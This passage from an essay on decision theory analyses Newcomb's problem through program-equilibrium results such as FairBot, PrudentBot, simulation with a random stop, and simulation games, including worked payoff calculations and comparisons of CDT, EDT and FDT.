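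Barasz and colleagues call the prisoner's dilemma with an exchange of source code analogous to Newcomb's problem. To apply FairBot to the boxes, suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if it can prove that the chooser's program will one-box. The chooser's program can read the predictor's code too. If the system of proof is reliable, the results are:

| The chooser's program | Opaque box | Winnings |
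|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-boxes | Empty | $1,000 |
| One-boxes if it can prove that the box is full, and otherwise two-boxes | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxes if it can prove that the box is full, and otherwise one-boxes | Empty | $0 |

The third program succeeds for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. The fourth two-boxes if it can prove that the box is full, and otherwise one-boxes. If the predictor could prove that this program would one-box, the program could prove that the box was full and would two-box, making the predictor's proof false. So there is no such proof, and the box stays empty. The program then finds no proof that the box is full, so it takes only the empty box.

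The result also depends on what the programs try to prove. Suppose the predictor fills the box unless it can prove that the chooser will two-box, and the chooser's program one-boxes unless it can prove that the box is empty. Löb's theorem then produces proofs of two-boxing and an empty box, so the chooser gets only $1,000, even though both rules look more generous. *In Strategic Time* draws the same lesson from a reversed FairBot, which defects against itself. When a loop has more than one stable solution, the programs have to be designed to look for a particular one.

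FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. In Newcomb's problem, a similarly prudent chooser would one-box only if the predictor would leave the opaque box empty for a two-boxer. If a machine fills that box for everyone, she should take both.

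A program cannot search through every possible proof. But *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) reports that Andrew Critch showed FairBots still cooperate if they check only proofs up to some sufficiently large length. Proving much about a large neural network may still be impossible in practice, so later work turned to programs that run each other instead.

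### Simulation with a random stop

An obvious program for the prisoner's dilemma would simulate its opponent and copy its move. Two such programs would never finish, because each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this by making the program cooperate with a small probability e, without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent and copies its move. Eventually, one program in the chain of simulations will cooperate without simulating, and every program above it will copy that choice.

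Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat. When two of these programs play each other, the chain runs for about 1/e steps on average, or 100 steps when e is 0.01. If the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 for a lone defector and 0 for the cooperator, a program that always defects against this one earns 4 with probability e and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3e. That is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation as long as e is at most 2/3.

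We can give Newcomb's predictor the same design. With probability e it fills the box outright. Otherwise it simulates the chooser's program and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. Suppose that the program cannot tell whether it is running in a simulation. A program that always one-boxes gets $1,000,000. A program that always two-boxes gets the transparent box every time and finds a full opaque box only when the predictor has filled it outright, so on average it gets

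$1,000 + e × $1,000,000.

One-boxing therefore earns more when

(1 − e) × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means that 1 − e must exceed 0.001. With e at 0.01, the two-boxing program averages $11,000. Even with e at 0.5, it averages only $501,000. A predictor could fill half of all boxes without looking at anyone and still make one-boxing far more profitable.

Randomising does not help the chooser either. If her program one-boxes with probability q, both in the simulation and in reality, it averages

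[e + (1 − e) × q] × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000.

This rises steadily with q whenever 1 − e exceeds 0.001, so the best program always one-boxes. Neal found a small gain from mixing against a predictor that runs three simulations, but that gain came from the predictor's majority rule, which a predictor with one simulation does not have.

Oesterheld proves that FairBots and programs with a random stop also cooperate with each other. The simplest version uses a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. In Newcomb's problem, a similar program acting as the chooser would look for a proof of "if I one-box, the box is full". It can easily find one when the predictor has a random stop, because the predictor either fills the box outright or copies what the chooser does. The chooser therefore one-boxes and gets the million, although it shares no code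 with the predictor.

### How simulations become rounds

The condition that 1 − e must exceed 0.001 has the same form as the condition for one-boxing in the repeated game, where d, the value now of a dollar in the next round, must exceed 0.001. The winnings match too. In the repeated game with no fixed end, always two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 + $1,000 / (1 − d) if the first box is full. Multiplying by 1 − d turns this total into a weighted average per round:

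(1 − d) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

If d equals 1 − e, the two-boxing program earns exactly this much from a single prediction. Filling the box outright corresponds to the first round, in which tit for tat cooperates because there is no earlier move to copy, and each simulation corresponds to a round that has already happened.

A program that simulates the predictor in return makes the rounds easier to see. Suppose the program takes both boxes if the simulated predictor fills the box, and otherwise takes one. Let F be the probability that the predictor fills the box. Then F = e + (1 − e) × (1 − F), so F = 1 / (2 − e). The program's choices reverse at each level of simulation, just as a player in the repeated game might alternate between two boxes and one. With e at 0.01 and d at 0.99, the results are:

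| Program | Matching strategy in the repeated game | Average winnings in either case |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | Always one-box | $1,000,000 |
| Does the reverse of what a simulated predictor does | Alternate, starting with two-boxing | About $503,000 |
| Always two-boxes | Always two-box | $11,000 |

Kovarik and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a device that simulates all the players together. Each time the players are about to choose, the device runs a simulation of the whole situation with probability p, which may contain further simulations. The players see the results before choosing. Only choices made outside every simulation bring real payoffs. Kovarik and colleagues show that any set of strategies has the same expected payoffs here as in an infinitely repeated game in which each round counts p times as much as the one before. The deepest simulation corresponds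 to the first round, and the real choice to the last.

The proof compares two ways of paying players. If each round is followed by another with probability p, each round's chance of being the last is p times that of the round before. Paying only for the last round therefore gives the rounds the same relative weights as paying for all of them with a discount factor of p. This answers one worry about the unrolling argument, which adds up winnings from many paid rounds although Newcomb's chooser gets paid only once. A single payment can create the same incentives, provided the players don't know which round it is for.

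The argument depends on that proviso. Kovarik and colleagues consider a simpler device that runs one simulation with no further simulations inside it. Real players see the result before they choose, and simulated players see nothing. A player who sees a result therefore knows that she is real and that her opponent can no longer respond to her, so both defect. A single simulation is enough for Newcomb's predictor because the chooser doesn't see the result. But if her program could detect a simulation in some other way, it could one-box in the simulation, two-box in reality and win $1,001,000 whatever the value of e. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that a capable agent might always find some experiment that reveals a simulation.

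### Longer histories and more players

Oesterheld's program usually sees only one move by its opponent, so it can copy strategies such as tit for tat but not those that require a longer memory. It is also hard to extend to three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e, each simulation starts 2 − 2e new ones on average. That is more than one when e is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply without end.

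Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, avoid both limits by making the rounds explicit. Their program first draws a random number of earlier "time steps". If the number is zero, it moves without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates every program at each earlier step and responds to the whole history. It does this by controlling the random numbers the programs receive, and the simulated programs can't tell how many steps come after them. A predictor built this way could fill the box only if the player had one-boxed at every earlier step.

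Cooper and colleagues show that if all the programs can read the same random numbers, they can reach any possible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold her to. Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot reach everything in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, and exactly which equilibria they can reach is still unknown. This gap does not affect Newcomb's problem, where the simple program with a random stop is enough, but it does limit the claim that simulation turns every one-shot game into a repeated one.

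### Submitting a program and being one

In all these results about program games, the players are the people who submit the programs. Kovarik and colleagues note that the theory does not usually treat the programs themselves as rational players. Tennenholtz's program, for example, does not deliberate before it cooperates. In an interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026), *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, likewise observes that the early programs simply follow a rule that somebody has written into them.

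Submitting a program, like hiring the guard, causally affects the prediction, because the predictor reads or runs the submitted code. When 1 − e exceeds 0.001, CDT therefore recommends submitting a program that one-boxes, as do EDT and FDT.

Suppose the owner instead submits a program that reasons for itself according to CDT and is always certain that it is running in the real world. It two-boxes both in the real world and in the simulation, where it is wrong about where it is running. With e at 0.01, its owner can expect $11,000. An owner who follows CDT would therefore rather submit a simple program that one-boxes than one that reasons as she does.

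If the program may, for all it knows, be the simulation, and it cares about its owner's winnings, it has the causal reason for one-boxing that Neal described. Kovarik and colleagues distinguish this reason from Hofstadter's superrationality. In their set-up, an agent cooperates because another player may observe her choice in a simulation and respond to it. Superrationality doesn't rely on such observation, and it alone requires taking a position on Newcomb's problem.

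If the program knows that it is running in the real world, it also knows that the simulation has already finished, so only an acausal reason such as FDT's could justify leaving the transparent box behind.

A person standing in front of the boxes is in the program's position, not the owner's, because the predictor has already examined her.
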